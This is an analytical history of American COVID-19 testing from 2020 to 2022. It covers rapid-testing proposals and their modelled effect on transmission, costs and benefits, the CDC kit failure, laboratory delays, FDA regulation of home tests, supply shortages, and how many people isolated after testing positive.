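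Their simulation of a large city gave the same result. CU Boulder, the lead author's university, reported in its press statement *Frequent, rapid testing could turn national COVID-19 tide within weeks* that testing twice a week with a rapid test lowered R by 80%, while PCR on the same schedule, with results after up to 48 hours, lowered it by 58%. Real delays were often longer. At a press conference on 20 November, Mina said that PCR results were again taking four to seven days, which made the tests "completely useless" for stopping transmission (transcript in Harvard School of Public Health, *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, 2020).

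The thresholds were uncertain. The university put the PCR threshold at 5,000 to 10,000 copies and said that antigen tests needed about 1,000 times as much virus, which would be 5 million to 10 million copies. A strip with that threshold would miss the beginning of the contagious period, though the gap may be short. Roy Parker, one of the senior authors, said that the virus can grow from 5,000 copies to a million in 18 to 24 hours. At that speed it would reach 10 million in another eight to ten hours. Larremore et al. got similar results when they repeated their simulations with a threshold of a million copies.

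### The simulations

Larremore et al. first simulated 10,000 separate infections. They assumed that 35% of infected people would feel ill enough to isolate within three days of their peak viral load, and that the other 65% would isolate only if they tested positive. They also assumed that everyone would take every test on schedule and isolate completely after a positive result.

Weekly testing removed 62–66% of total infectiousness, and fortnightly testing removed 45–47%. Using a rapid test instead of PCR changed these figures by only a few percentage points, as long as both gave immediate results. The figures probably overstate the benefit of testing somewhat, because the baseline was a population in which nobody tested or stayed home sick. Part of the reduction seems to come from people who would have isolated anyway.

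Two models then simulated people infecting each other. One had 20,000 people who all mixed freely, as on a large campus, with about one new infection a day arriving from outside. The other had 8.4 million people with the households and age structure of New York City, and began with 100 infections. Neither included contact tracing. If each infected person would have infected 2.5 others without testing, testing everyone every three days suppressed the outbreak and weekly testing kept surges small. With fortnightly testing, which was Romer's schedule, infections were out of control. A 46% reduction from 2.5 leaves R at 1.35, between the estimates of Cleevely and colleagues and of Siddarth and Weyl.

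Mina had a strong case that testing frequency mattered much more than test sensitivity. That remained true when Larremore et al. varied their assumptions about how infectiousness depends on viral load and how many people notice symptoms.

The result that attracted the most attention came from a different simulation, in which testing began after an epidemic had infected 4% of the population. In it, some people refused to take part, and poor collection made one in ten samples that should have been positive come back negative. If 75% of people took a rapid test every three days, the epidemic moved "toward extinction within 6 weeks", and total infections after testing began were 88% lower than without testing.

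R was only 1.5 when testing started in this simulation. Larremore et al. call this figure R0, but they chose it to represent an epidemic that other measures had already slowed. Masks, distancing and closures therefore accounted for much of the total reduction in transmission. If R had been 2.5, the same testing programme would have held infections roughly steady.

### How many people have to take part

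The percentages for infectiousness removed fit into the earlier formula for R under testing, which makes it possible to check most of the claims that Mina and his colleagues made:

R = R(before testing) × (1 − participation × share of infectiousness removed)

Participation here counts only people who both test and isolate if positive. A later paper, *Enhanced testing can substantially improve defence against several types of respiratory virus*, gives the same formula with a separate term for how much people reduce their contacts after a positive result.

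The table uses the middle of each range from Larremore et al., and the university's figure of 80% for testing twice a week. The number of tests assumes a population of 330 million.

| Who tests, and how often | Tests a day | R, starting from 1.5 | R, starting from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, every two weeks | 24 million | 0.81 | 1.35 |
| Half, every week | 24 million | 1.02 | 1.70 |
| Everyone, every week | 47 million | 0.54 | 0.90 |
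| Half, twice a week | 47 million | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Three quarters, twice a week | 71 million | 0.60 | 1.00 |

For a given number of tests, it is better to have more people testing less often, because a person gains less from a second weekly test than from a first. Mina often said that the plan would work even if half the country ignored it, but it would have been much less effective without them.

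Testing half the population weekly does not bring R below 1 from either starting point. Yet the university claimed in the first sentence of its statement that this schedule "would drive the virus toward elimination within weeks". Larremore et al. made a much more modest claim in the paper, that weekly testing with 50% participation could "reduce the peak and length of the outbreak". They reported near-extinction only when 75% of people tested every three days, which would take about 82 million tests a day in the United States, three and a half times as many as testing half the population weekly.

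Immunity could make the university's claim somewhat more plausible. If a tenth of the population had already recovered and the starting figure of 1.5 did not account for them, R would be 0.92 instead of 1.02. Infections would then halve about every six weeks, which is much too slow for elimination within weeks. In the statement, Mina more cautiously said that cases could fall to "very manageable levels" within a few weeks.

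The formula also assumes that people who refuse tests are spread evenly through the population. Larremore et al. made the same assumption, listed it as a limitation, and warned that clustered refusal, or refusal to isolate after a positive result, could be a serious obstacle. If half the population tests weekly, R starts at 1.5, and the people who test never meet those who don't, R falls to 0.54 in the first group but stays at 1.5 in the second, where the epidemic keeps growing. Real communities mix more, but the average R of 1.02 is too optimistic wherever people who refuse tests live and work together.

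### Stopping the spread by Christmas

Mina made his best-known forecast in November, as the winter wave grew, in Time's *How We Can Stop the Spread of COVID-19 By Christmas*. He proposed that the government send antigen tests to every household willing to take part. If half the population tested every four days, he wrote, the virus would no longer spread enough to sustain the outbreak, which would collapse. He expected little need for contact tracing, because contacts would already be testing themselves. He said that if the country acted at once, Americans could return to school and work, travel and see their families before Christmas. He cited Slovakia, which had just screened much of its population, as evidence.

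At the press conference on 20 November, Mina said that if half of Americans began testing twice a week the next day, the virus would be "well under control within a month". In December, at a Heritage Foundation event with Romer, he gave figures close to those in *American Scientist*. He said that 100 infected people would become 400 in a month without the programme, but 20 with it. The foundation published the event as a lecture, *Rapid COVID Tests* (Romer, Mina and colleagues, 2021).

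These figures are consistent with the model. With a five-day generation time, growth from 100 to 400 in 30 days means an R of about 1.26. If half the population tests twice a week and isolates when positive, the formula gives an R of 0.76, and 100 infections fall to 19 after a month. By Christmas, five weeks after the press conference, new infections would have been about 86% lower. Even that large a drop would have left far too many cases to trace one by one, because the country was near a record peak.

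The plan called for too few tests. Testing half the country, or 165 million people, every four days takes about 41 million tests a day, but Mina planned for 10 million to 20 million. At the press conference he said that this many would be enough to produce "herd effects", and a moment later he described half the country testing twice a week, which takes 47 million a day.

With 20 million tests a day, 80 million people, or 24% of the population, could test every four days. R would fall from 1.26 to about 1.02, and infections would stay roughly level. With 10 million tests a day, R would be about 1.14, and infections would double in a month. In December, Mina gave a range of "10–20 or 30 million" a day, well short of what his schedule required.

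The main problem was supply, not money. In Time, Mina estimated $5 billion for factories and another $10 billion for a year of tests. At 41 million tests a day, the tests would cost $20 billion to $40 billion, which is still very little compared with the cost of the pandemic. But the factories did not exist yet, and Christmas was about five weeks away. The federal government had bought 150 million rapid tests from Abbott Laboratories, enough to supply Mina's schedule for less than four days.

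Mina and Romer also had somewhat different ideas of what testing was for. Mina told the Heritage audience that people should continue whatever precautions they were already taking. Romer suggested setting a target for R and lifting restrictions as testing expanded, keeping R at the target. He estimated that each dollar spent on testing and isolation would allow the country to lift restrictions that cost at least $10. Both uses are sensible, but the same reduction in R cannot be used both to bring infections down faster and to lift restrictions.

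### Costs and benefits

The economic argument for screening did not depend on near-elimination. Mina developed it with Andrew Atkeson of UCLA and Michael Droste and James Stock of Harvard in *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests* (2020), which combined an epidemic model of five age groups with a 66-sector model of the American economy. In the simulations, people go out and spend less when deaths are high or rising, and they grow tired of restrictions when unemployment stays high. Testing lowers deaths, and people then return to work and shops. The economic benefits were typically 4 to 15 times the costs, not counting the value of lives saved. A version published through the Minneapolis Fed gives a range of 2 to 15.

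*Saving lives and spurring growth* (Clement 2021) describes three versions of a weekly testing programme lasting seven months. In the first two, 25% of people isolate after a positive rapid test alone, and 75% do so after a PCR test confirms the result. The third replaces the PCR test with a second rapid test, which eliminates most false positives, and 50% of people isolate.

| Programme | Testing cost | Added GDP | Added federal tax revenue | Deaths averted |
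|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR confirmation for half of positives | $50 billion | $244 billion | $67 billion | 65,000 |
| PCR confirmation for all positives | $55 billion | $541 billion | $149 billion | 152,000 |
| Two rapid tests, no PCR | $28 billion | $395 billion | $108 billion | 117,000 |

Confirming every positive result instead of half of them costs another $5 billion and more than doubles the number of deaths averted. Both programmes use the same rapid test, but more people believe the result and stay home when every positive is confirmed.

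In Time, Mina quoted the figures for the third programme and said it would have run from June to December 2020. The study supports his view that the government should have bought the tests. It gives less support to a forecast that the epidemic would collapse within weeks, because people in this model become less careful as deaths fall, so some of the benefit of testing is more economic activity instead of fewer infections.

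By 9 December, vaccines were arriving and the same four researchers had updated their estimates in *Economic Benefits of COVID-19 Screening Tests with a Vaccine Rollout* (Atkeson, Droste and colleagues, 2020). They found that testing people every ten days from 1 January would avert 38,000 deaths if vaccination went quickly, while starting on 1 February would avert only 16,000. In a similar scenario with more mask-wearing, raising the test's sensitivity from 70% to 90% increased the number of deaths averted from 34,000 to 39,000. A month's delay therefore led to several times as many extra deaths as using the less sensitive test. The simulated programme stopped once deaths fell below 100 a day, so it did not aim for elimination.

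Paltiel, Zheng and Sax (2021), who had not worked with Mina, reached a similar conclusion with more pessimistic assumptions. In *Clinical and Economic Impact of Widespread Rapid Testing to Decrease SARS-CoV-2 Transmission*, they simulated 60 days of weekly home testing, starting from an R of 1.3. They assumed that half of people would use their tests, half of those who tested positive would isolate, and a fifth of those in isolation would give up each day. Testing reduced infections from 15 million to 11 million and deaths from 125,000 to 106,000, at a cost of $1.1 million for each death averted, which they considered a very good return. But 11 million infections in two months is far from the end of an epidemic, and in their simulations testing began to contain it only when 80% of people used the tests, 75% of those who tested positive isolated, and few of them gave up.

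### The dispute over accuracy

Critics objected that antigen tests missed too many infections, especially in people without symptoms, and some groups claimed the share missed was 30%, 50% or even 70%. Mina replied in Time that the debate was "settled". He wrote that the tests were more than 98% sensitive when people were most contagious, and that they looked worse in studies because researchers compared them with PCR, which can stay positive for weeks after a person stops being infectious. He called it a myth that the tests worked less well in people without symptoms, arguing that a strip responds only to the virus.

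Mina was right that PCR is a misleading standard for a screening test, and that a strip cannot distinguish between two people with the same viral load. But if "contagious" means having a high viral load, a figure of 98% is not very informative, because a high viral load turns the strip positive. The later comparison with live virus by Hakki and colleagues is a better check. In that study, the strips did worst early in an infection, the stage that many people without symptoms are in.

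A test's sensitivity matters less when people test more often. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies* (2020) modeled a campus of 5,000 students. In its model, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% reduced infections over a semester from 162 to 149 with daily tests, and from 1,840 to 1,118 with weekly tests. Sensitivity was therefore a minor issue for the daily testing that Mina proposed in August, but a larger one for the weekly testing that he and his co-authors were promoting by November.

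In the American Society for Microbiology's *SARS-CoV-2 Testing*, microbiologists agreed that frequent testing might make up for low sensitivity but pointed out that no real-world data supported the strategy and that its advocates had paid too little attention to cost and false positives.

Recent studies of Abbott's rapid test, BinaxNOW, had found about one false positive in every 200 tests. At 41 million tests a day, that rate would produce around 200,000 false positives daily. Mina proposed including three confirmatory tests with every 20 strips, so that people could check a positive result immediately. He expected this to raise specificity above 99.9%, which would reduce false positives to fewer than 41,000 a day.

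Atkeson and colleagues calculated that without confirmation, typically only 5% to 25% of people with a positive screening test would be infected, so they assumed that many would not isolate. Paltiel and colleagues deliberately chose a poor test, with a specificity of 95%, and attributed 68% of all days in isolation to false positives and 11% to true ones. Even so, the average person would spend only about four hours in isolation over two months because of false positives. The greater danger was that false positives would lead people to stop trusting the tests.

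Critics also worried that a negative result would falsely reassure people and lead them to take more risks. A negative result is most useful on the day of the test, and *Viral dynamics of acute SARS-CoV-2 infection* estimated how much sensitivity a screening test loses when people take it longer before an event. Mina told the Heritage audience that people had made the same argument about HIV tests and seat belts, and that it "just never holds up".

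The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show how people with a slight cough would behave after a negative test. Skittrall (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 screening*, modelled this case. With daily tests, perfect participation and immediate isolation, screening prevented 70% of transmission. With weekly tests, couriers, laboratory delays and the drop-out rates of other screening programmes, it prevented only 7%. If everyone with minor symptoms then went out instead of staying home, transmission was 14% higher than with no screening.

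Daily rapid tests at home did better in Skittrall's model, preventing 25% of transmission with the same drop-out rates. Even if everyone with minor symptoms stopped isolating, the tests would probably reduce transmission. By the same arithmetic, it would fall by about 8%, which would lower the R of 1.26 implied by Mina's December figures to about 1.16.

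## How many tests Americans could get, from February 2020

The Safra Center's plan needed 5 million tests a day, Romer's needed 25 million and Mina's about 41 million. Before vaccines became widely available, the United States reached a peak of about 2 million a day, in January 2021. Testing started late because the government's first test kit did not work, and for much of 2020 laboratories took so long to report results that testing did little to stop people spreading the virus. Cheap home tests, which don't need a laboratory, reached American pharmacies in spring 2021 and ran short before the end of the year.

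### The first test kit

When a new disease appears, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually makes the first American test and sends it to public health laboratories around the country. Companies later supply tests in larger numbers. On 4 February 2020 the FDA gave the CDC's PCR test an emergency use authorization, which is temporary permission to use a medical product during an emergency. The authorization took one day, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. By 10 February ten laboratories had reported problems with the test kit, and two days later 26 had.

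The kit looked for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. Plain water should always test negative, but in many laboratories it tested positive. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), by a team at the CDC, traced this to two faults. When the team ran a kit from the first batch on water, the N3 test gave a false positive 97% of the time and the N1 test 2% of the time. Synthetic viral material had got into the N1 ingredients while they were in a research laboratory for a quality check. The N3 test had a design flaw that let two of its ingredients stick to each other and produce a signal without any virus.

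The laboratory in charge had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. It did research and had no procedures for manufacturing a test. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the inspector general, found that the lead scientist had asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under pressure to hurry, another CDC laboratory made synthetic viral material and the kit's ingredients at the same time, which it normally avoided because of the risk of contamination. The CDC then shipped kits before it had finished checking them. An internal review obtained by NPR and described in KQED's *CDC Report* found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway.

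The manufacturing mistake in the CDC's test delayed testing for most of February because the FDA had authorized no other test and the government had no plan for what to do if the CDC's failed. The delay might otherwise have lasted only a few days. IFP points out that hospital and university laboratories ordinarily develop their own tests without the FDA, but for this virus the FDA wanted them to get authorization first. Many did not know that they could apply. Applicants also needed scarce samples of the virus to prove that their tests worked. Of the 226 developers who told the inspector general that they had looked for samples, 173 had trouble getting them.

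The FDA was also slow to notice how little testing was happening. It dealt with the developers of tests, not the laboratories using them, so it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were running the CDC's kit. On 21 February the CDC told it that only seven were. Laboratories whose only problem was N3 just needed to leave it out, but the FDA did not allow this until 26 February, more than two weeks after the first complaints.

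Three days later the FDA let qualified laboratories use their own tests for up to 15 working days before applying for authorization. Seven laboratories did so in the first week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May. But by 17 March, according to IFP's figures, the United States had tested only about 400 people per million, while South Korea had tested more than 5,000.

The lost weeks did the most damage to plans that relied on tracing, because those plans need more tests and tracers as cases rise. IFP cites an estimate that by March American tests had found fewer than 1% of infections. Even with a working kit, the United States might not have matched South Korea's results, but without one, health departments could not tell how many people they would have to trace.

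### Daily tests and the targets

Laboratories tested an average of 146,000 people a day in April 2020, according to *Coronavirus Testing Needs to Triple Before the U.S. Can Reopen, Experts Say*, which used figures from the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer group that compiled state data. *May 9 Update* (2020), on the finance blog Calculated Risk, reported that the daily total exceeded 300,000 for the third straight day on 9 May. The daily total reached roughly a million in October and peaked at about 2 million in mid-January 2021.

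| Date | Tests a day | Share of 5 million | Share of 20 million | Share of 25 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 146,000 | 3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 9 May 2020 | 301,000 | 6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 14 January 2021 | 2.0 million | 40% | 10% | 8% |
| 4 March 2021 | 1.5 million | 30% | 7.5% | 6% |

Allen and colleagues had wanted 5 million tests a day by early June 2020 and 20 million by late July, and Romer wanted every American tested every two weeks. Testing every American once would have taken laboratories about six years at the April rate and five and a half months at the January peak.

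Other targets were more modest. In early May, Harvard's Global Health Institute called for more than 900,000 tests a day, according to KSJD's *U.S. Coronavirus Testing Still Falls Short* (2020). The country reached that level in the autumn, when it had far more cases to find.

Between 9 May 2020 and 14 January 2021, daily tests in the United States grew almost sevenfold, but the cases they found grew nearly ninefold. On 9 May, 8.4% of tests were positive, or about 12 tests for each case found. Calculated Risk's *January 14 COVID-19 Test Results* (2021) gives 222,944 positives among 2,010,144 tests, or nine tests for each case. The Safra Center had based its targets on South Korea, which ran 25 tests per case at its peak. To match that ratio in January, the United States would have needed 5.6 million tests a day. The center's figure of 5 million would therefore have been about right even for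 the winter if contact tracers had been able to handle 220,000 new cases a day, but they did not have that capacity.

### Waiting for results

The daily totals make the progress look better than it was, because many results arrived too late to be useful. LabCorp, one of the two largest commercial laboratory companies, had been returning results one to two days after collecting a sample. In its *Media Statement* (2020) of 8 July, it warned that the average might now be four to six days because of rising demand and a shortage of supplies and equipment. MedTech Dive (2020) reported in late July that most patients of LabCorp's rival Quest Diagnostics were waiting a week or more, and some as long as two weeks. In August, MedTech Dive reported that CNN had obtained internal Quest records showing an average of more than eight days when the company was announcing five. Quest replied that its public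 number was a forecast.

Delays grow quickly once a laboratory receives more samples than it can process. LabCorp could handle about 130,000 a day in early July. If it had received 150,000 a day, its backlog would have grown by 20,000 a day, and after three weeks each new sample would have waited more than three days to be processed. To clear a backlog, a laboratory needed more machines, chemicals, plastic parts and trained staff, which laboratories worldwide were also trying to get. Many testing machines accept only their own manufacturer's supplies, so a laboratory that ran out of one brand often could not switch to another.

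The quickest way to shorten the queue was to test fewer people, and Quest tried to limit orders for lower-risk patients. That made sense for a company serving hospitals, but a screening programme needs to test people who feel well, because they are still going out and meeting others.

The COVID States Project's *COVID-19 Testing* (2020), a survey of 19,058 Americans in July, found that people who had a nasal swab waited 4.1 days on average for the result. Only 37% had it within two days, and 10% waited ten days or more. The average fell to 2.7 days in September, but these waits don't include the time spent trying to get a test. In the August and September surveys, described in *COVID-19 test result times*, respondents waited an average of 6.2 days from looking for a test to getting the result. Across all months, Black respondents waited almost a day longer for results than white respondents.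 By December, finding a test and getting the result still took 4.6 days, according to the project's *Update on COVID-19 test turnaround times* (2021).

Hakki and colleagues later found that people shed live virus for a median of five days. In August, someone who started looking for a test on their first contagious day would therefore typically have learned the result after they stopped being contagious. A positive result could still help a tracer find contacts, but many of those contacts would already have been infecting others.

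### Payment and purchasing

From March 2020, federal law required health insurers to cover coronavirus tests at no charge to the patient. In June, the Trump administration told insurers that the requirement applied only to tests for diagnosing or treating an individual, and not to screening employees or monitoring the general public. A healthy shop assistant who wanted a test every week therefore needed an employer willing to pay for it.

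From 16 March 2020 the FDA allowed manufacturers to sell diagnostic tests before it had reviewed them, but few did so. One that did told the inspector general that insurers would not pay for its test without FDA authorization. Manufacturers also needed authorization to qualify for certain protections against lawsuits.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, paid laboratories up to $100 for a PCR test, ten times the price in Romer's plan. Mina told Harvard Magazine that his fiancée's grandmother in rural Ohio had been billed $400, and that laboratories had "a lot of incentive" to carry on as they were. The payment rules favoured expensive tests for patients and provided almost no money for cheap tests that healthy people took at home.

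Congress provided $25 billion for testing in a relief bill in April 2020. Romer told PBS, in *What's the key to U.S. economic recovery?*, that this was enough to get going but not enough overall. Congress added about $22 billion in December and $48 billion in March 2021 for testing, tracing and related work, bringing the total within a year to roughly the $100 billion Romer wanted. But the money went to many agencies and all the states, for many purposes, and nobody used it to sign a contract for 20 million tests a day.

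A manufacturer would have wanted an advance-purchase contract before building factories, because they take months to build and the owner loses money if the epidemic fades first. Demand for tests is also unusually unstable, since people want them when cases are rising and lose interest a few weeks later. A company that has to guess will build enough capacity for an ordinary month and run out in a bad one. For this reason, IFP recommends that the government agree to buy tests in advance. In December 2020, Mina wanted something similar, with Congress giving small companies $1 billion to expand production.

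The Safra Center's proposed Pandemic Testing Board could have placed the orders, but the government never created it. The White House called itself a "supplier of last resort" in April 2020 and left most of the buying to the states, which bid against each other for the same swabs and chemicals. Maryland's governor, Larry Hogan, bought 500,000 tests from South Korea that month, but they were faulty and the state had to replace them. No state had much reason to finance a factory, because people in other states would have received most of the tests and most of the benefit.

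### Home tests

Under American law, a diagnostic test that a company sells is a medical device, and the FDA has to decide whether it works. In an emergency, the company need only give good reason to believe that the test may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. In practice, the FDA judged antigen tests largely by how often they agreed with PCR, which Mina considered the wrong comparison for a test meant to find contagious people. Irene Bosch, the founder of E25 Bio, had developed a cheap antigen test early in the pandemic, but it was not sensitive enough for the FDA. "You could have antigen tests saving lives since the beginning of the pandemic," she told Talking Points Memo.

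The FDA had some reason to be careful. In March 2020 it had allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which detect past infections, without authorization. By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market, some of them unreliable, and on 4 May the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply for authorization. After this experience, its officials were unlikely to let companies sell home tests without authorization.

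In July 2020 the FDA relaxed its standard for home tests. Its instructions for companies that wanted to sell them recommended a lower sensitivity than for laboratory tests, according to CLP's *FDA Posts New Template for COVID-19 Diagnostics for Non-Lab Settings*. The FDA authorized the first home test almost four months later, on 17 November, according to KFF's *Rapid Home Tests for COVID-19*. The test, made by Lucira, detected the virus's genetic material and required a prescription. The first home antigen test followed on 15 December and did not need a prescription, but few people could find one. Abbott and Quidel received permission to sell cheaper tests over the counter at the end of March 2021.

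Other companies waited longer. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which reviewed the process for the FDA, found that the median decision time rose from 29 days early in the pandemic to 99 days in November 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why are rapid tests for COVID-19 in such short supply?* (2022). Tim Stenzel, who ran the FDA office responsible, blamed incomplete applications and bad data. The inspector general's findings partly support him. Because the FDA accepted every application, it received a record number, many of them poor and from companies that had never dealt with the agency before.

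Bad applications were not the only problem. ProPublica's *Here's Why Rapid COVID Tests Are So Expensive and Hard to Find*, which Hot Air excerpted in November 2021, describes the case of WHPM, a Los Angeles biotech company. The company ran a trial following the FDA's directions and submitted the results in March 2021. In late May a reviewer asked for information that the company said it had already provided. WHPM answered within two days. In September the FDA wrote that it had found other deficiencies, would not review the rest of the application, and would put even a corrected version at the back of the queue.

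With few approved competitors, prices stayed high. In autumn 2021, a pharmacy charged $23.99 for two tests, or about $12 each, when they were in stock, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's reprint of the ProPublica article. Mina had wanted the government to give such tests away for a dollar or less. At the pharmacy's price, a family of four testing twice a week would have spent $96 a week, or about $5,000 a year.

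The federal government paid Abbott about $760 million in August 2020 for the 150 million rapid tests mentioned earlier, or $5 each, and sent them mainly to states, nursing homes and other institutions. In February 2021 it agreed to pay the Australian company Ellume about $230 million to supply 8.5 million home tests and help build an American factory. These purchases were useful for protecting particular places but far too small for screening the population.

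Demand then fell as cases declined and vaccination spread. The average number of tests dropped from above 2 million a day in mid-January to just over a million in mid-February, according to Advisory Board's *Coronavirus testing has plummeted* (2021). It had recovered to about 1.5 million on 4 March, according to Axios' *A worrying decline in COVID testing* (2021), although testing in Michigan and some other states had fallen by half. Home tests reached pharmacies just as people were losing interest in testing. Abbott cut production in early summer, closed a factory in Illinois and laid off workers.

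Within weeks the Delta variant was driving cases up again, and pharmacies began to run out of tests. A company cannot reopen a factory as fast as an epidemic grows, because it first has to hire people and order materials. The Biden administration committed about $3 billion to rapid tests in September and October. KFF describes a federal programme, announced in late October, to find good manufacturers and bring their tests to the American market. It also describes a simpler FDA review process. These measures were reasonable but came a year too late for Mina's purposes.

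### Omicron and the free tests

The Omicron variant arrived about a month later. On 9 December 2021, a week after President Biden made rapid tests a major part of his response, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rapid coronavirus tests are still hard to find in many places* (2021) described patchy supplies and high prices. Omicron had by then been confirmed in at least 21 states. By 27 December, many pharmacies had sold out of rapid tests, and Ohio and New Hampshire had run out of free ones, according to Michigan Public's *Why rapid COVID tests are in short supply in the U.S* (2021).

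In late January 2022, when cases were already falling, the government began mailing free tests to anyone who asked, starting with four per household. According to IFP, the Postal Service had delivered them to more than half of American households within three months. But there were few tests per person. Biden had promised a billion in total, which would have supplied Mina's plan of November 2020 for about 24 days.

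From 15 January 2022, a less famous rule required private insurers to pay for up to eight home tests per person each month, without a doctor's order. This came closer to what Mina had wanted, because eight tests a month is about one every four days, which was his schedule. If the rule had existed in late 2020 and there had been tests to buy, it would have removed most of the cost for privately insured people.

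The mailing programme stopped taking orders in September 2022 because Congress had not provided more money. The administration restarted it that December, when cases were expected to rise, then paused and resumed it several times until it ended in March 2025. The requirement for private insurers ended in May 2023 with the public health emergency. Lucira filed for bankruptcy in February 2023, citing the slow approval of its combined test for COVID-19 and flu. The FDA announced the test's authorization two days later.

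### What held supply back

American home tests were expensive in 2021, which ProPublica blamed on "overzealous regulation and anemic government support". Comparisons with Europe suggest that regulation was the main reason. Germany's regulator began giving home tests special approval in February 2021, supermarkets were selling them in March, and competition among many brands brought the price down. By the autumn, according to ProPublica, a home test in France, Germany or Belgium cost about as much as a cappuccino.

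British and American regulators reached opposite decisions about the same rapid test. From April 2021 everyone in England could get two free rapid tests a week, many of them made in China for an American company, Innova. In June the FDA told Americans to throw Innova's tests away, because the company had distributed them without authorization and the FDA doubted its performance data. British regulators reviewed the test again and kept it in use. They may have been wrong about its accuracy, but their decision kept it available to the public.

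Approval alone would not have been enough, however. Britain's tests were free because the government bought them in enormous quantities, regardless of monthly demand. A more permissive FDA would have lowered American prices, but it would not have given Abbott a reason to keep its factory open in the summer of 2021.

Regulation does little to explain the testing shortages of 2020 after the first few weeks. The FDA had authorized 117 tests by late May, and in July laboratories were short of supplies and equipment rather than authorized tests. By then the main constraints were limited testing capacity and the lack of a large buyer willing to pay to expand it.

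A president who cared more about testing would have helped, but only if someone in the government had also ordered tests well before people wanted them. Many people blamed Donald Trump, who told a rally in June 2020 that he had asked officials to "slow the testing down" and whose administration never adopted anything like the targets of 5 or 20 million. Joe Biden wanted more testing and had tens of billions of dollars to spend on it, but his administration put most of its effort into vaccination and still ran out of tests eleven months after he took office.

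Weak demand is the least convincing explanation for limited testing in 2020, when people were waiting days for an appointment. It mattered in 2021, but demand for tests at $12 each is weak evidence of how many people would have used free ones.

American supply eventually passed the Safra Center's lower target of 5 million tests a day. IFP reports that companies backed by a federal programme called RADx supplied more than 6.7 billion tests between late 2020 and the end of 2022, an average of about 8 million a day, though people did not use all of them. But supply almost certainly could not have risen from 300,000 a day in May 2020 to 5 million in early June. Even Britain did not offer everyone free tests until a year after Romer published his plan, when the winter wave was over and vaccination was well under way. To have enough home tests by November 2020, the United States would have had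 to order them that spring, before anyone had good evidence that they worked. The government took that risk with vaccines, buying hundreds of millions of doses before the trials were finished.

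## Isolation, caution and fading fear, 2020 to early 2021

A positive result prevented infections only if the person who received it then isolated. Larremore et al. assumed that everyone would. Atkeson, Mina and colleagues assumed that only 25% of people would isolate after an unconfirmed positive screening test. Surveys later found rates well above 25%, at least among people who had sought a test.

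The behaviour of the rest of the public was probably a bigger obstacle to near-elimination. Americans were careful when deaths were high and less so when they fell, so a testing programme that worked would have weakened some of the caution it depended on.

### What people did after a positive test

*Isolation and Quarantine for Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) in the United States* (Oeltmann, Vohra and colleagues, 2023) has the most useful American figures. It reports an early 2022 survey of a representative panel of adults. Among those who had tested positive, about 80% said they had isolated for at least five days the first time, and 60% for at least ten.

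People who tested at home were somewhat less likely to isolate. Moonan, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Home-Based Testing and COVID-19 Isolation Recommendations, United States*, used the same survey and found that 78% of home testers isolated at all, compared with 84% of people tested by a health worker. Of those who isolated, 64% of home testers and 73% of the others did so for the full recommended time. Together, these figures imply that about 50% of all home testers and 61% of the others completed the recommended isolation. The comparison adjusts for age, income and household size but not for how ill people felt, and someone with mild symptoms is probably more likely both to test at home and to go out the next day. Still, Mina's plan relied on home tests, which people would take without a health worker there to explain a positive result.

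From September 2020, people in England had a legal duty to isolate after a positive test. The Office for National Statistics interviewed 1,168 people who had just tested positive in April 2021, and 84% reported following every rule. The government dropped the duty in February 2022, and the share who fully isolated fell from 80% to 53% within about a month, according to The Independent's *Only half of people with Covid fully self-isolating since rule change*. Dropping the duty also signalled that the government was less worried, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the law alone.

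The lowest figure is for people who felt ill. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) pooled 37 surveys from the first 11 months of the pandemic. Only 43% of people with a cough, a fever or a lost sense of smell or taste stayed at home throughout, although about 70% of people without symptoms said they would if they developed symptoms. Only 18% of those with symptoms had requested a test.

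| Group | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults after a first positive test, 2020–22 | Isolated at least 5 days | 80% |
| The same | Isolated at least 10 days | 60% |
| US adults, positive home test, 2021–22 | Isolated as long as the guidelines asked | about 50% |
| US adults, positive test from a health worker, 2021–22 | The same | about 61% |
| England, positive test, April 2021, legal duty | Followed all the rules | 84% |
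| England, positive test, March 2022, no legal duty | Fully isolated | 53% |
| UK, symptoms, 2020–21 | Never left home while they should have isolated | 43% |

These are all self-reports, and people tend to report good behaviour. The review *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Behavior Related to COVID-19 Testing* found that studies that recorded daily behaviour were more likely to report low adherence than studies that asked about intentions. The English survey of April 2021 reached only 17% of the people it tried to interview, and people who were breaking the rules by going out may have been harder to reach.

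The people in these surveys also differ from the people screening would have found. Most people who sought a test in 2020 probably felt ill or had met someone who was. Screening would have given positive results to people who felt well, and the surveys do not show separately how many such people isolated.

However, ten days was longer than most people needed to isolate. People typically shed live virus for about five days, so isolating promptly for five days would have prevented most of the remaining transmission. Oeltmann and colleagues did not ask how long people waited before isolating, and in the summer of 2020 many Americans stopped being contagious before they got their results.

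### Lost wages and sick pay

Isolation is expensive for anyone who can't work from home. In the April 2021 survey in England, 27% of people lost income because they isolated. Of those who left home when they should not have, about a third went to the shops and a quarter went to work, school or university. Smith and colleagues found that people in financial hardship, people with a dependent child and people working in key sectors were less likely to isolate. These are correlations, but lack of money, childcare and work probably did make it harder for people to stay home.

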